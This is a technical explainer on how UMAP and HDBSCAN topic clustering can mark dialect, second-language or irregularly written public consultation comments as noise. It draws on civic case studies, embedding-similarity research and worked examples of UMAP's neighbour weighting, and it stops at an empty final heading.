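# How UMAP and HDBSCAN treat stylistically unusual comments as noise

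## How written comments are grouped, and what the label noise means

Councils, ministries and survey teams that ask the public for written comments often sort the replies by computer. The software turns each comment into a list of numbers, groups comments with similar lists, and names each group. UMAP followed by HDBSCAN, a common pair of algorithms for the grouping, leaves some comments ungrouped and labels them as noise.

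Suppose a Scottish council asks residents what would improve their area. One writes, "The number 14 is always late and half the time it doesn't turn up." Another makes the same complaint in Scots: "The 14's aye late, an hauf the time it disnae come ava." The software puts the first comment in a cluster of 212 named "transport" and labels the second -1, HDBSCAN's code for noise. The council's report then counts 212 comments on transport, although at least 213 came in. This example is invented, and a good language model might well handle that particular sentence, but an opinion can drop out of the count because its author used nonstandard writing. Nonstandard here means dialect, second-language phrasing, or irregular spelling or punctuation, measured against the standard written variety that most comments use.

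Sorting comments by machine mainly saves time. Hiroshima Prefecture tried it on 2,953 free-text comments from residents about the region's digital future. One official reported sorting about 3,000 answers in under thirty minutes, when staff had earlier needed several days to do it by hand. Ferreira, da Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Clustering of Civic Proposals*, add that hand sorting requires people who know each policy field and which part of government is responsible for it, and that such people are expensive. Carnegie Endowment (2026) says more generally that exchanges usually lose depth as the number of participants grows, and that AI synthesis tools offer a partial solution.

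### From a comment to a label

The sequence starts with an embedding model, a language model that reads a text and returns a list of numbers, the embedding, such that texts with similar meaning usually get similar lists. A list may hold several hundred numbers or a few thousand. Software commonly compares two embeddings $a$ and $b$ by their cosine similarity,

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{|a|\,|b|},$$

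which equals 1 when both point in exactly the same direction. The step is there because people make one point in many ways. To a method that only counts words, "the bus never comes" and "public transport is unreliable" have nothing in common. Their embeddings should lie close together.

UMAP then reduces the embeddings to a few dimensions while trying to keep each point near its closest neighbours. Grootendorst (2022), in *BERTopic*, justifies this with earlier work showing that as dimensions are added, the distance from a point to its nearest neighbour approaches the distance to its farthest. A distance across hundreds of dimensions adds up hundreds of small differences, and the sums tend to be similar, which makes it harder for any method to find dense regions. A Japanese practitioner, nishio (2024), in *pTTTC2024-11-12*, skipped the compression and ran HDBSCAN directly on the 3,072-dimensional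 embeddings of 7,574 opinions. Only 739 of them ended up in clusters, which was enough for nishio, who wanted just the densest groups. Without a run with UMAP on the same opinions, we can't tell how much the compression would have helped.

HDBSCAN identifies clusters as dense regions in the compressed space, and some clusters may be much denser than others. The analyst sets min_cluster_size, the smallest number of points that can form a cluster, and the algorithm returns however many clusters it finds. The older method k-means needs the number of clusters in advance and puts every point into one of them. HDBSCAN has an advantage in an open consultation because the organisers can't know beforehand how many subjects residents will raise. However, it may leave points in sparse regions out of every cluster. The percentage of comments left out is the noise share of the run.

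Last, the clusters need names. BERTopic, a widely used topic-modelling package that by default runs an embedding model, UMAP and HDBSCAN in sequence, scores each word $t$ in each cluster $c$ by

$$W_{t,c} = tf_{t,c} \cdot \log\left(1 + \frac{A}{tf_t}\right),$$

where $tf_{t,c}$ is the number of times the word occurs in the cluster, $tf_t$ the number of times it occurs in all clusters together, and $A$ the average number of words per cluster. Take clusters that average 2,000 words. If "bus" occurs 120 times in the transport cluster and 150 times overall, it scores about 319. If "the" occurs 130 times in the cluster and 2,600 times overall, it scores about 74, so "bus" goes into the name and "the" does not. Many teams now hand the top words to a large language model (LLM) and ask for a short title. Either way the name comes from the comments inside the cluster. If the Scots comment is outside,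 "disnae" cannot appear among the typical words for transport, however many residents would use it.

### Top2Vec and BERTopic

Angelov (2020), in *TOP2VEC*, combined UMAP and HDBSCAN to group documents by topic. Top2Vec starts with document vectors, typically of 300 dimensions, from doc2vec, an embedding method that learns from the collection itself. UMAP reduces these vectors to five dimensions, using each point's 15 nearest neighbours, and HDBSCAN then finds clusters of at least 15 documents. Angelov chose these values because they gave the best results in experiments. Each topic is the average of its cluster's original vectors, and the words whose vectors are nearest to that average describe it.

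Doc2vec drops every word that occurs in the collection fewer times than a set minimum, which can exclude dialect spellings. Angelov found that a minimum of 50 worked best, but noted that the right value depends on the collection. At that setting, a spelling such as "hauf" that appears in thirty comments contributes nothing to their vectors.

Grootendorst's BERTopic keeps the order of the steps but changes the first and last. It takes its embeddings from language models already trained on large amounts of other text, so the embeddings don't depend on the consultation for their vocabulary. It names clusters with the word score above, because the words nearest a cluster's average may misrepresent it when the cluster has an irregular shape.

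Angelov writes that documents labeled as noise are best thought of as "not being descriptive of a prominent topic". Grootendorst writes that the label keeps "unrelated documents" out of the clusters and expects this to improve the descriptions of topics. These interpretations are often reasonable, but HDBSCAN receives only coordinates. Anything that moves a comment in the embedding, whether its subject or its style, can move it out of a dense region and cause it to be labeled as noise.

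Top2Vec and BERTopic also treat noise documents differently after labelling them. Top2Vec leaves them out of the averages that define its topics, but then assigns every document to the nearest topic and measures topic sizes from those assignments. The Scots comment would have no influence on what "transport" means, but would still be counted there if transport were the nearest topic. In BERTopic's basic sequence, the comment stays at -1, the label for outliers. A noise label can therefore remove a comment from the topic counts and prevent it from influencing what the topics are. Adding the comment back to the counts later does not restore that influence.

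Grootendorst's tests could not have revealed either loss. He scored topic coherence, which measures how strongly a topic's top words go together, and topic diversity, the percentage of unique words across topics. Both scores are calculated from word lists, so a model could set aside half the documents and still do well. Angelov, by contrast, scored Top2Vec after assigning every document to a topic, so documents that HDBSCAN had rejected affected the result. Grootendorst's test collections were 16,309 newsgroup posts, 2,225 BBC News articles and 44,253 of Donald Trump's tweets. Only the newsgroups resemble a consultation in having many untrained writers.

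### Civic uses

Ferreira and colleagues applied BERTopic to Brasil Participativo, the Brazilian federal government's participation platform. They took 10,186 proposals from a climate plan, a multi-year government plan and a youth congress, and removed 164 duplicates and empty entries. They converted the text to lower case, stripped punctuation and reduced words to their dictionary forms. This cleaning evens out some irregular writing before embedding, but not regional vocabulary. A large embedding model trained on Brazilian Portuguese outperformed the others they compared, including multilingual models. The best settings, with a minimum topic size of 10, gave 56 topics.

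An LLM then named the topics in at most three words each, and topic -1 was named "Outliers". To check the result, Ferreira and colleagues compared the topics of 2,008 held-out proposals with official government subject headings that another LLM had assigned. Adding seed words from the official vocabulary raised the adjusted Rand index, which measures agreement between two groupings after allowing for chance, from 0.21 to 0.31 for the broad headings. They filtered out the outliers before this comparison, so the scores cover only proposals that were assigned to a topic. They do not report how many outliers there were.

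Talk to the City, an open-source tool from the AI Objectives Institute, has been used on large sets of opinions in Japan. In *TTTC*, nishio used it on 5,957 opinions extracted from 2,013 people in an Agency for Cultural Affairs consultation on AI and copyright. The Tokyo Metropolitan Government analysed 27,915 opinions for its long-term strategy with this and similar methods, according to nishio's *シン東京2050ブロードリスニング*. The AI Objectives Institute's product page, *Talk to the City*, describes a pipeline in which LLMs extract the key arguments from the raw material and the tool groups similar ones into clusters and subclusters. The page mentions no category for arguments that don't fit any cluster.

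It is unclear what the tool does with points that HDBSCAN rejects. In *Talk to the City*, nishio describes the clustering as BERTopic with UMAP and HDBSCAN, so one would expect many outliers. Yet the working notes on the 7,574 opinions describe the conventional version as trying to classify all the data into clusters, and call this "forced clustering". HDBSCAN does not do that by itself, so a map on which every opinion has a cluster needs a further rule for the rejected points. An unusual opinion then stays in the report, but it may be placed in a cluster where it does not belong. nishio complains of clusters in which the AI's explanation was mixed up with very different material.

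Later tools related to this one don't use the noise label. Kouchou AI, the 2025 Japanese adaptation that Hiroshima Prefecture tested, still uses UMAP, but then merges similar opinions step by step into the number of clusters the user has set, so no opinion is labelled -1. Talk to the City Turbo has no scatter plot. According to nishio, an LLM draws up topics and subtopics and assigns the extracted opinions to them. Anyone reading a consultation report therefore needs to know which version produced it.

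Some projects use HDBSCAN but then assign topics to the comments it rejects. *Community-Informed AI Models for Police Accountability* (2024) describes using embedding, UMAP and HDBSCAN to group responses from a survey of Los Angeles residents, with GPT-4o suggesting names for the clusters. The researchers then trained a classifier on the most representative topics and used it to assign the outliers. *PUBLICSPEAK* (2025), a study of public comments to city governments, used BERTopic only to discover topics. The researchers refined these using their knowledge of the field and had an LLM choose the best topic for each comment. This gives an odd comment a topic, but if HDBSCAN rejected the comment during discovery, it did not contribute to the topics BERTopic suggested.

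### Three reasons for the same label

The word "noise" can mislead because it is also used to judge a comment's content. Hiroshima Prefecture uses it for posts that contain no opinion, such as an advertisement for currency trading that mentioned the governor's election, and its staff instructed the LLM to leave those out. HDBSCAN's label means only that a comment fell outside every cluster, which can happen in at least three ways.

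A comment labelled noise may say something rare. If one resident in three thousand writes about bats roosting in the bus depot, no dense region forms around the comment, and Angelov's description is accurate. Whether the comment should be left out of the report is a separate question, because a fact that only one person knew can change the outcome of a consultation.

A comment labelled as noise may say very little, or several things at once. One answer in Hiroshima read, in full, "don't know"; another gave only the words "applying for bulky waste collection". Such texts give an embedding model little information. A comment about buses, potholes and library hours, on the other hand, may land between three clusters. In *Should UMAP results be clustered?*, nishio (2024) shows points between clusters on a map of 3,970 data points from an opinion survey. DBSCAN, which HDBSCAN extends, labelled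 a band of points between two groups as noise, and nishio suggests reading them as hard to place on either side rather than as far away from everything. The data were answers for and against, with no free text, so they illustrate the geometry but are not evidence about language. In *文埋め込みに対するグラフベースクラスタリング*, 新妻, 中分 and colleagues raise a related objection to using UMAP with HDBSCAN on text. They argue that the approach treats topics as separate islands, while meanings can run continuously from one to the next.

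A comment labelled as noise may also say something common in an uncommon way, like the complaint about the number 14. Angelov's description is wrong for such a comment, because the comment is about a prominent topic. The Top2Vec experiments include an extreme case of texts being grouped by form. Among 18,831 newsgroup posts, 23 consisted mostly of encrypted content or source code, and Top2Vec gave them their own topic. With a minimum cluster size of 15, ten such posts could not have formed one. The same threshold applies to dialect, so a handful of similar comments may become noise, while a few more may form a tiny cluster separate from other comments that make the same point. Encrypted text is much stranger than Scots, though, and an embedding model that fails on encrypted text may still handle Scots.

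Several of these reasons can also apply at once, as in a four-word comment in dialect about a rare subject. The label doesn't show which ones apply, so someone has to read the comment. A more direct test is to rewrite the comment in the standard variety without changing its meaning and run the sequence again, preferably several times because UMAP's results vary between runs. If the rewritten comment regularly joins the transport cluster and the original does not, the wording was responsible. The two versions can only be grouped differently in this way if the embedding model gave them noticeably different positions.

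## How far dialect and spelling move a comment in an embedding

An embedding model receives a comment as a series of tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words from a fixed list. The list tends to include standard spellings but often lacks others, which are then split into fragments. Yang (2026) notes in *The Dialect Tax* that "building" may be a single token, while "buildin'" may become three ("build", "in" and the apostrophe). If the model's training text contained "buildin'" often enough, the two spellings may still produce nearly the same embedding. Otherwise, the fragments can move the comment away from others with a similar meaning.

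Splitting words into more tokens is unlikely to be the whole explanation. In the tweets Yang studied, African American English needed only 0.07 more tokens per word than standard American English. When Yang fed chat models text one character at a time, which removes the difference in splitting, they still solved problems less accurately in African American English. For clustering, the distance between the two versions of a comment matters more than its cause, and anyone can measure it by embedding both.

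### Dialect compared with typing errors

Yang measured the cosine similarity between dialect and standard versions of the same texts using EmbeddingGemma, a Google model with 300 million parameters that returns 768 numbers per text. In the first of two collections, a program had used rules to convert standard American sentences into African American, Appalachian, Chicano, Indian and Singaporean English. Across 429 sentences, the average similarity to the standard version was above 0.98 for all five dialects. The second collection paired tweets in African American English with standard English versions written by people, and the average was 0.92.

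For comparison, Yang introduced random typing errors into the standard texts and translated them into six languages. The table gives the results for the tweets, with each similarity converted to a distance. For embeddings scaled to length 1, the conversion is

$$|a-b| = \sqrt{2 - 2\cos(a,b)}.$$

| Version compared with the standard tweet | Cosine similarity | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of characters replaced | 0.956 | 0.30 |
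| Extra characters inserted at a rate of 5% | 0.951 | 0.31 |
| African American English | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| 15% of characters dropped | 0.840 | 0.57 |
| Irregular capitals | 0.702 to 0.786 | 0.65 to 0.77 |
| Translation into another language | 0.534 to 0.872 | 0.51 to 0.97 |
| Unrelated text | 0.41 | 1.09 |

Similarities near 1 understate differences. A similarity of 0.98, for example, corresponds to a distance of 0.20. Measured by distance, the human-written dialect was about twice as far from its standard version as the rule-made dialect was, and more than a third as far as an unrelated text was. Because these distances are calculated from average similarities, they slightly overstate the average distances. The averages also don't show how far individual comments moved, and those that moved furthest are most at risk of losing their neighbours.

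Dialect moved the tweets further than light typing errors did, but less than heavy ones. In the 66-character complaint about the number 14, an error rate of 5% would affect about three characters, and dropping 15% would remove about ten. Few people leave out that many letters. Irregular capitals had the largest effect of any typing irregularity, but Yang capitalised either every other letter or a random half, and few people type that way. The test didn't include comments typed entirely in capitals, which are more common. Converting everything to lower case before embedding, as Ferreira and colleagues did in Brazil, removes any effect of capitals.

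The gap between 0.98 and 0.92 may arise partly because rules of this kind mainly change grammar, while people who write in dialect also choose different words and spellings. *DialectGen* (2025) reports a similar contrast for image generators, which performed significantly worse when a request contained dialect words but not when it contained dialect grammar. This is only an analogy, because image generators use a different kind of text encoder. The tweets also seem to have been easier to move in general, since the mildest of Yang's errors and translations left them at 0.956 but the rule-made sentences at 0.978. Length may also play a part. *Finding Meaning in Embeddings* (2026) tests short and long sentences separately because changing one word can matter more in a sentence of five words than in one of twenty. Consultation comments are often short and are written by real people, so 0.92 is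 probably the better guide, although consultation comments differ from tweets.

An analyst can't find displaced comments just by looking for text that is hard for a language model to predict. *Different Perturbations, Different Mechanisms* (2026), which covers dialects of German, Italian and Arabic, found that dialect text was generally harder to predict than standard text. In Yang's data, however, the versions that were harder to predict tended to stay closer to the original, with correlations of 0.54 and 0.43 in the two collections. Singaporean English had nearly five times the perplexity (a measure of how unpredictable each token is) of the standard sentences, but its similarity to them was still above 0.98. Translations were often easy to predict and moved a long way.

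### Why a distance of 0.40 can matter

Yang concludes that the model treats the paired texts as equivalent in meaning, which is a reasonable reading because 0.92 is far above the 0.41 for unrelated texts. But clustering a consultation means comparing comments that all answer the same question, and two hundred of them may complain about the same buses. Whether the Scots comment is clustered with those complaints depends on how 0.40 compares with the distance between an ordinary bus complaint and its nearest neighbours.

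Suppose that neighbouring complaints in standard English have a similarity of 0.95, which is a distance of 0.32. In hundreds of dimensions, two unrelated changes are usually close to perpendicular, so Pythagoras gives a rough estimate of the distance from the dialect comment to one of those neighbours:

$$\sqrt{0.32^2 + 0.40^2} \approx 0.51.$$

The dialect comment is then about 1.6 times as far from its neighbours as they are from one another. If neighbouring complaints have a similarity of only 0.80, the distance between them is 0.63, and the same shift puts the dialect comment 0.75 from them, less than a fifth farther. The dialect comment might well fall outside the dense region in the first case but probably wouldn't in the second, although the dialect had the same effect in both.

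These neighbour similarities are invented, and the real ones have to come from the corpus being analysed. They depend on how narrow the question is, how long the answers are and how many there are. In a larger consultation the nearest neighbours are usually closer, so a shift of the same size matters more.

An analyst also can't carry a similarity score over from another model or processing step. *Automatic generation of DRI Statements* (Flechtner, 2025) used UMAP to reduce embeddings to 50 dimensions, then compared several hundred thousand paragraphs from Swiss news articles on health costs with short summaries of subtopics. The 50,000 best matches all scored above 0.92, but the lists for different subtopics overlapped by about 80%, so a score of 0.92 in that space did little to distinguish subtopics.

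A direct check is to rewrite a sample of nonstandard comments in the standard variety and measure how far each moves in the embedding. These distances can then be compared with the distance from every comment to, say, its tenth nearest neighbour in the same embedding model. If the rewrites move comments much less than the distance to the tenth neighbour, style is unlikely to decide the grouping.

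### Shared shift and scatter

The direction of the move matters as well as its size, because it determines whether dialect comments on the same topic stay together. If Scots moves every comment the same way, the Scots complaints about buses keep their distances from one another and end up together in a new place. If each comment moves in its own direction, the Scots complaints end up apart from one another as well as from those in standard English.

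The two effects can be written as parts of one displacement. Let $s_i$ be the embedding of comment $i$ in standard English and $d_i$ its embedding in dialect. Then

$$d_i = s_i + \mu + \varepsilon_i,$$

where $\mu$ is the average displacement over all the comments, the shared shift, and $\varepsilon_i$ is whatever remains for comment $i$, the scatter. Write $\sigma^2$ for the average squared length of the scatter. If the scatter is unrelated from one comment to the next, and both parts are unrelated to the comments' subjects, the distances are roughly

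$$|d_i - s_j|^2 \approx |s_i - s_j|^2 + |\mu|^2 + \sigma^2,$$

$$|d_i - d_j|^2 \approx |s_i - s_j|^2 + 2\sigma^2.$$

The shared shift cancels between two dialect comments, while the scatter counts twice. With the invented neighbours at 0.32 and a total displacement of 0.40, this gives:

| Pair of bus complaints | Shared shift only | Scatter only |
|---|---|---|
| Standard and standard | 0.32 | 0.32 |
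| Dialect and standard | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Dialect and dialect | 0.32 | 0.65 |

Dialect comments are closer to one another than to standard comments only if the squared size of their shared shift, $|\mu|^2$, is larger than their scatter, $\sigma^2$. A shared shift can produce a separate cluster of dialect complaints about buses if there are at least min_cluster_size of them. Scatter can't produce a cluster, because it leaves each dialect comment alone at the edge of the standard group, where its nearest neighbours are standard comments that are closer to one another than to the dialect comment.

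Yang's average of 0.92 is compatible with either pattern because it measures only how far each tweet moved. The paired tweets could show which pattern holds in that collection if their displacement vectors were averaged and the squared length of that average were compared with the average squared length of the individual displacements. If the first value is much smaller than the second, the displacements mostly cancel and the effect is scatter.

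There is indirect evidence of a shared component. Yang trained a linear classifier on the internal states of nine chat models, and it distinguished African American from standard English versions of reasoning problems with at least 99% accuracy in every model. That would be hard unless the dialect versions consistently differed in some direction. But a classifier can detect a small, consistent shift even when the scatter is much larger. The internal states of a chat model are also not the embeddings that BERTopic uses.

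*IDIOLEX* (2026) adds evidence from Arabic, using a model trained to represent how people write rather than what they write about. The model placed sentences with the same meaning from different cities closest together when the cities were in the same country, farther apart when they shared only a dialect region, and farthest apart when they were in different regions. This suggests that related dialects share features that an embedding can capture. A general-purpose model is less likely to preserve those features because it is trained to match texts by meaning.

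When an embedding preserves style, UMAP and HDBSCAN will form clusters based on it. In *Reducing Authorship Attribution Risk in Student Texts Through Style-Conditioned Rewriting*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran both algorithms on style embeddings of student forum posts. They combined the clusters from several runs into 14 groups, with registers ranging from formulaic questions to analytical essays.

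Typing errors seem more likely to scatter comments than to shift them in the same direction, because people who type badly make different mistakes in different words. Scots writers share spellings such as "aye" and "disnae". I expect dialect with established spellings to produce a larger shared shift, but Yang's averages don't test this.

Comments in one dialect may cluster because their writers have the same complaints, so the cluster doesn't prove that dialect shifted the embeddings. Residents of one Scots-speaking village, for example, might all complain about one bus route. Li and colleagues met this problem with all-MiniLM-L6-v2, the small general-purpose model that BERTopic uses by default for English. Among 319 posts by 30 students, posts by the same student were clearly more similar than posts by different students, but they attributed this largely to subject matter, since a student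 tends to post within the same course. Comparing two versions of the same comment avoids the problem.

### How much style general-purpose embeddings keep

General-purpose embeddings keep some information about style, but subject matter usually has more influence. *STEB* (Rivera Soto, Wegmann and Aggazzotti, 2026) tested 40 models on tasks where style matters, such as grouping texts by author or level of formality. It scored the clusters from 0 to 100 on how well they matched the style labels. The best model trained for style scored 25.9, while the general-purpose models all-mpnet-base-v2 and Qwen3-Embedding-8B scored 8.5 and 2.7. If style dominated their embeddings, the general-purpose models should have scored much higher.

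The embeddings still contain information about style, however. Rivera Soto and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to predict linguistic features from the embeddings, with each feature divided into five equally common levels. For the three general-purpose models in their main results, the classifiers chose the right level 43% to 49% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Style may therefore have little effect on a map of comments about many subjects but more effect when all the comments are about the same subject.

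Icard, Zve and colleagues (2025) came closer to that situation in *Embedding Style Beyond Topics*. Raymond Queneau's *Exercices de style* tells of the same small incident among bus passengers in dozens of styles. They took 73 of these versions and had GPT-4o rewrite them all in the terse style of Félix Fénéon, whose very short news items cover many subjects. They also had GPT-4o rewrite 73 of Fénéon's items in Queneau's various styles. This gave them sets of texts in which subject, style, both or neither varied. They embedded the texts with twelve models, in French and in English, and measured how far each set spread around its centre.

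Varying the subject spread the texts out more than varying the style did in nine of the twelve models in French and eleven in English. The effect of style was less consistent. When the texts covered many subjects, varying the style increased the spread in every model. When they all told the bus story, which is closer to a consultation, varying the style increased the spread in eight models in French, though not significantly in one of them. In English, it significantly reduced the spread in six models.

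The reversal is a reason not to assume that unusual style always pushes texts apart, but it is hard to interpret. The English instructions limited the uniform rewrites of the bus story to fewer than 30 words, so length changed along with style. Icard and colleagues also measured the spread after UMAP, and distances in its output may not match those in the original embeddings. Queneau's exercises are deliberately extreme, while a resident who writes "disnae" is changing style much less.

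*Measuring Embedding Sensitivity to Authorial Style in French* (2026) applied the same measure of spread to thirteen models. It again used a story about a bus journey, this time in 96 variations by Stéphane Tufféry. It compared these with passages by Proust, Céline and Yourcenar, and with versions of the bus story that three language models had rewritten in those writers' styles. Differences in spread correlated with differences in features such as letter patterns, names and word variety, but the significant correlations were only about 0.1 to 0.2, and a correlation of 0.2 accounts for about 4% of the variation. Céline is the most relevant of the three because he wrote in a spoken register with nonstandard forms. The correlation with letter patterns was 0.16 for his own text and 0.14 for the imitations, so most of this weak signal remained when every text was about the same bus journey.

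Neither French study included dialect comments from ordinary writers. Together with the *STEB* scores, the two studies suggest that style measurably affects these embeddings, and that the size and even the direction of the effect depend on the model. A team that finds no style effect with one model should test again if it switches models.

Words can also strongly influence how texts cluster when there is no difference in dialect. Flechtner wanted to draft statements for the Deliberative Reason Index, a survey measure of how consistently participants in a deliberation connect their reasons with their preferences. In one attempt, Flechtner applied UMAP and HDBSCAN, and then BERTopic, to the news paragraphs on health costs. The clusters formed around keywords and names, such as pharmaceutical companies and government ministries, instead of around arguments. Flechtner gave up on this approach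 and sorted the paragraphs by their similarity to prepared summaries.

The material was journalism, not participants' comments, and it contained far more company names than a consultation on local buses would. But it was all about one broad subject, and within that subject particular words seem to have determined which paragraphs were grouped together. If the same happens with comments, a complaint that names the number 14 bus may be grouped with others that name it, whatever dialect they are in. A comment that uses a dialect word in place of the usual keyword could be separated from others on the same topic.

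### Second-language and mixed-language comments

People writing in a second language may choose unusual phrases, make grammatical errors or switch languages within a sentence (code-mixing). *IndicTriMix* (2026) generated sentences mixing three languages and compared each with its single-language versions, using two multilingual embedding models and a word-by-word measure. The average similarity was above 0.85 on every measure, which for the embedding models corresponds to a distance of less than about 0.55.

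That figure is consistent with a larger move than the 0.40 for Yang's tweets, but the studies used different models, so the two numbers are not directly comparable. A program also generated the mixed sentences from parallel translations, and the researchers used high similarity as evidence that it had worked well. People who mix languages spontaneously may do so less tidily, so human-written examples could move further than generated ones, as with dialect.

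*Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) is a relevant lead on learners' writing. A probe is a simple classifier that reads one property from an embedding, like the ones Rivera Soto and colleagues used for linguistic features. The failure named in the title would be consistent with second-language writing having no single shared direction in the embedding, which would make learners' comments more likely to scatter than to form a separate cluster. But collections of learner writing also differ in their tasks and in the learners' first languages, and either difference could make a probe fail.

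Measuring how far a learner's phrasing moves a comment requires pairs, such as a learner's sentence and a teacher's correction of it, rather than probes. The errors in "I am waiting the bus since one hour" hardly affect its meaning, and comparing its embedding with that of the corrected sentence would show how far they move the comment. The corrections should change only the language, because a teacher who also clarifies the argument changes the meaning.

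## What UMAP does to a comment with few close neighbours

A dialect comment may be fairly isolated in the embedding, lying 0.40 from its nearest neighbour when similar comments in standard English lie 0.20 from theirs. UMAP removes much of this isolation because its result depends mostly on how the distances to a comment's neighbours compare with one another, and little on how large those distances are.

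*UMAP* (McInnes, Healy and Melville, 2018) describes an algorithm with two phases. The algorithm first builds a graph in which edges join each point to its nearest neighbours, and each edge has a weight between 0 and 1. It then arranges the points in a few dimensions so that points joined by high-weight edges end up close together. The original distances affect this arrangement only through the graph.

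### From distances to weights

UMAP finds the $k$ nearest neighbours of every comment, where $k$ is the setting n_neighbors, 15 by default. Let $d_{ij}$ be the distance from comment $i$ to its neighbour $j$, and let $\rho_i$ be the distance from $i$ to its nearest neighbour, ignoring exact duplicates. The edge from $i$ to $j$ then has the weight

$$w_{i \to j} = \exp\left(\frac{-\max(0,\ d_{ij} - \rho_i)}{\sigma_i}\right),$$

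and UMAP chooses $\sigma_i$ separately for each comment so that its $k$ weights add up to $\log_2 k$. Subtracting $\rho_i$ gives the nearest neighbour a weight of $e^0 = 1$, however far away it is. With 15 neighbours the weights add up to 3.91, which leaves 2.91 for the other fourteen.

This example uses four neighbours, which are easier to follow by hand and whose weights add up to 2. Suppose a bus complaint in standard English has neighbours at distances of 0.20, 0.25, 0.30 and 0.35. Rewriting it in dialect moves it by about 0.35, slightly less than the average of 0.40 for Yang's tweets, in a direction unrelated to its subject. Its nearest neighbour is now 0.40 away, by Pythagoras' theorem.

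| Neighbour | Distance, standard version | Weight | Distance, dialect version | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| Second | 0.25 | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.56 |
| Third | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.29 |
| Fourth | 0.35 | 0.16 | 0.49 | 0.14 |

The weights hardly change, because the move adds the same amount to every squared distance. The neighbours keep their order, and a smaller $\sigma$ (0.048 instead of 0.082) makes up for the narrower gaps between their distances.

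Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) prove in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* that adding a constant to all the squared distances in a collection does not change the possible outputs of t-SNE, an older method of the same kind as UMAP. UMAP lacks this exact property, but when they made the same change to cell data, UMAP's map kept the same clusters and only their positions changed.

UMAP's designers intended this. According to *How UMAP Works*, in the documentation for the standard Python package umap-learn, many points in high-dimensional data would otherwise have no real connection to any other point. A point's tenth neighbour is often only slightly farther away than its first, so the differences between these distances are more informative than the distances themselves.

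### One-way edges

Because every comment has its own $\rho$ and $\sigma$, the edge from $i$ to $j$ can have a different weight from the edge from $j$ to $i$. UMAP merges the two weights, $a$ and $b$, into

$$a + b - ab.$$

If the weights are independent probabilities that each edge exists, this is the probability that at least one of them does.

Suppose the standard comment nearest to the dialect comment has four neighbours within 0.35. The dialect comment is 0.40 away, so it is not one of the four nearest, and the return edge has a weight of 0. The merged weight is $1 + 0 - 0 = 1$, so the dialect comment keeps its link at full strength. If the other three neighbours don't have the dialect comment on their lists either, the total weight of the dialect comment's edges stays at 2.

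The standard version is better connected. If its four neighbours have it on their own lists with the same weights, the merged weights are 1.00, 0.79, 0.50 and 0.30, which add up to 2.6. Other comments may also have it on their lists, which adds more edges. The dialect comment has neighbours too, and remains isolated only in that it appears on few other comments' lists.

The asymmetry should be strongest in large, dense topics. In a topic with 200 bus complaints, most complaints probably have fifteen neighbours closer than the dialect comment. In a topic with only ten, UMAP has to fill each list of fifteen with more distant comments, which are likely to include the dialect comment.

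### How the layout moves a comment

In the second phase, UMAP repeatedly picks edges, choosing heavier ones more often, and pulls their two ends together. Each time, it also pushes one end away from a few randomly chosen points (five by default, according to umap-learn's *UMAP API Guide*). A comment whose edges have little total weight gets fewer pulls but also fewer of these pushes, so weak connections alone don't drive it to the outside of the map.

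If all the dialect comment's neighbours are bus complaints, it should land among them, because nothing pulls it anywhere else. Experiments with other kinds of outliers support this inference from the algorithm. Herrmann, Kazempour and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing cluster analysis via topological manifold learning*, ran UMAP on artificial two-dimensional data with two clusters, two outliers and some scattered noise points. The outliers and noise points ended up "forced into the clusters", even though the output also had two dimensions and UMAP had no need to discard anything. Herrmann and colleagues suggest that the rule linking every point to its nearest neighbour may make it impossible to preserve outliers in general.

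Another test used 770 points, with four of the six clusters consisting of a few outliers each. DBSCAN alone scored a perfect 1 on the adjusted Rand index. After UMAP, its best score was 0.97, and a second measure of agreement fell from 0.97 to 0.88. Both scores depend mostly on the large clusters, so a handful of dialect comments could disappear into a larger group with only a small drop in either.

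Bergam and colleagues saw the same tendency with text. When they added artificial outliers to embeddings of BBC News articles, UMAP tended to place the outliers deep inside clusters, while t-SNE kept them at the edges. These outliers were random vectors with a variance of 32, in a collection only about 1.5 across, so they were far more extreme than any dialect comment. They also had no meaning, so no cluster was the right one for them. The result makes it plausible that UMAP would place a dialect comment inside a cluster, but it doesn't show whether that cluster would match the comment's topic.

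A comment may instead end up at the edge of a group or between groups. This should happen when its neighbours belong to different topics, for instance because a dialect word has replaced the keyword that most bus complaints share, so its graph edges pull it in several directions. Its starting position can also affect where it ends up. *The Shape of Attraction in UMAP* (2025) examines random starting positions and attributes failures to reach the usual layout to weak attraction over long distances. By default, UMAP takes starting positions from the graph, which should make such failures less common.

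UMAP does place some points far from all the others, as *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* (2025) reports for the internal states of a LLaMa language model. A few of these outliers sometimes squeezed all the other points into a small part of the map. Maps fitted to 100,000 points often had no such outliers, while those fitted to 500,000 nearly always had some. In one case, outliers that practically overlapped on the map had a cosine similarity of only about 0.08. Unusual comments that UMAP places together may likewise have little in common. The frequencies probably don't carry over to consultations, because these usually have far fewer comments and because comment embeddings differ from internal states.

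### When dialect comments form an island

UMAP can place dialect comments in a separate island if most of their neighbours are also dialect comments. This requires dialect to shift the comments in the same direction, as described earlier, and it also depends heavily on how many dialect comments there are.

Suppose there are eight dialect complaints about buses and UMAP uses its default of 15 neighbours. Each complaint has seven dialect neighbours, at distances evenly spaced from 0.30 to 0.36, and eight standard ones, evenly spaced from 0.50 to 0.57. Solving for $\sigma$ shows that even the nearest standard neighbour has a weight below 0.01, and about 99% of the weight on each dialect comment's own neighbour list goes to other dialect comments.

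With only two dialect complaints, each has one dialect neighbour at a distance of 0.30 and fourteen standard neighbours at 0.50 to 0.63. The nearest standard neighbour now has a weight of about 0.30, and the fourteen together have roughly three quarters of the total weight. The pair would probably join the standard complaints. An island can therefore form with fewer comments than n_neighbors, but two are probably too few. These distances are invented, and a wider spread among the dialect comments would strengthen their links to the rest.

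UMAP can keep a small, distinctive group together as an island, but the evidence for this comes from images. In *Outlier Detection in Large Radiological Datasets using UMAP* (2024), UMAP placed unusual X-ray images in small satellite clusters beside the main groups, while the alternative methods scattered the same images among the others. Whether dialect comments are distinctive enough to stay together depends on the embedding model, so we can't infer this from the X-ray results.

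### Why UMAP often reduces noise

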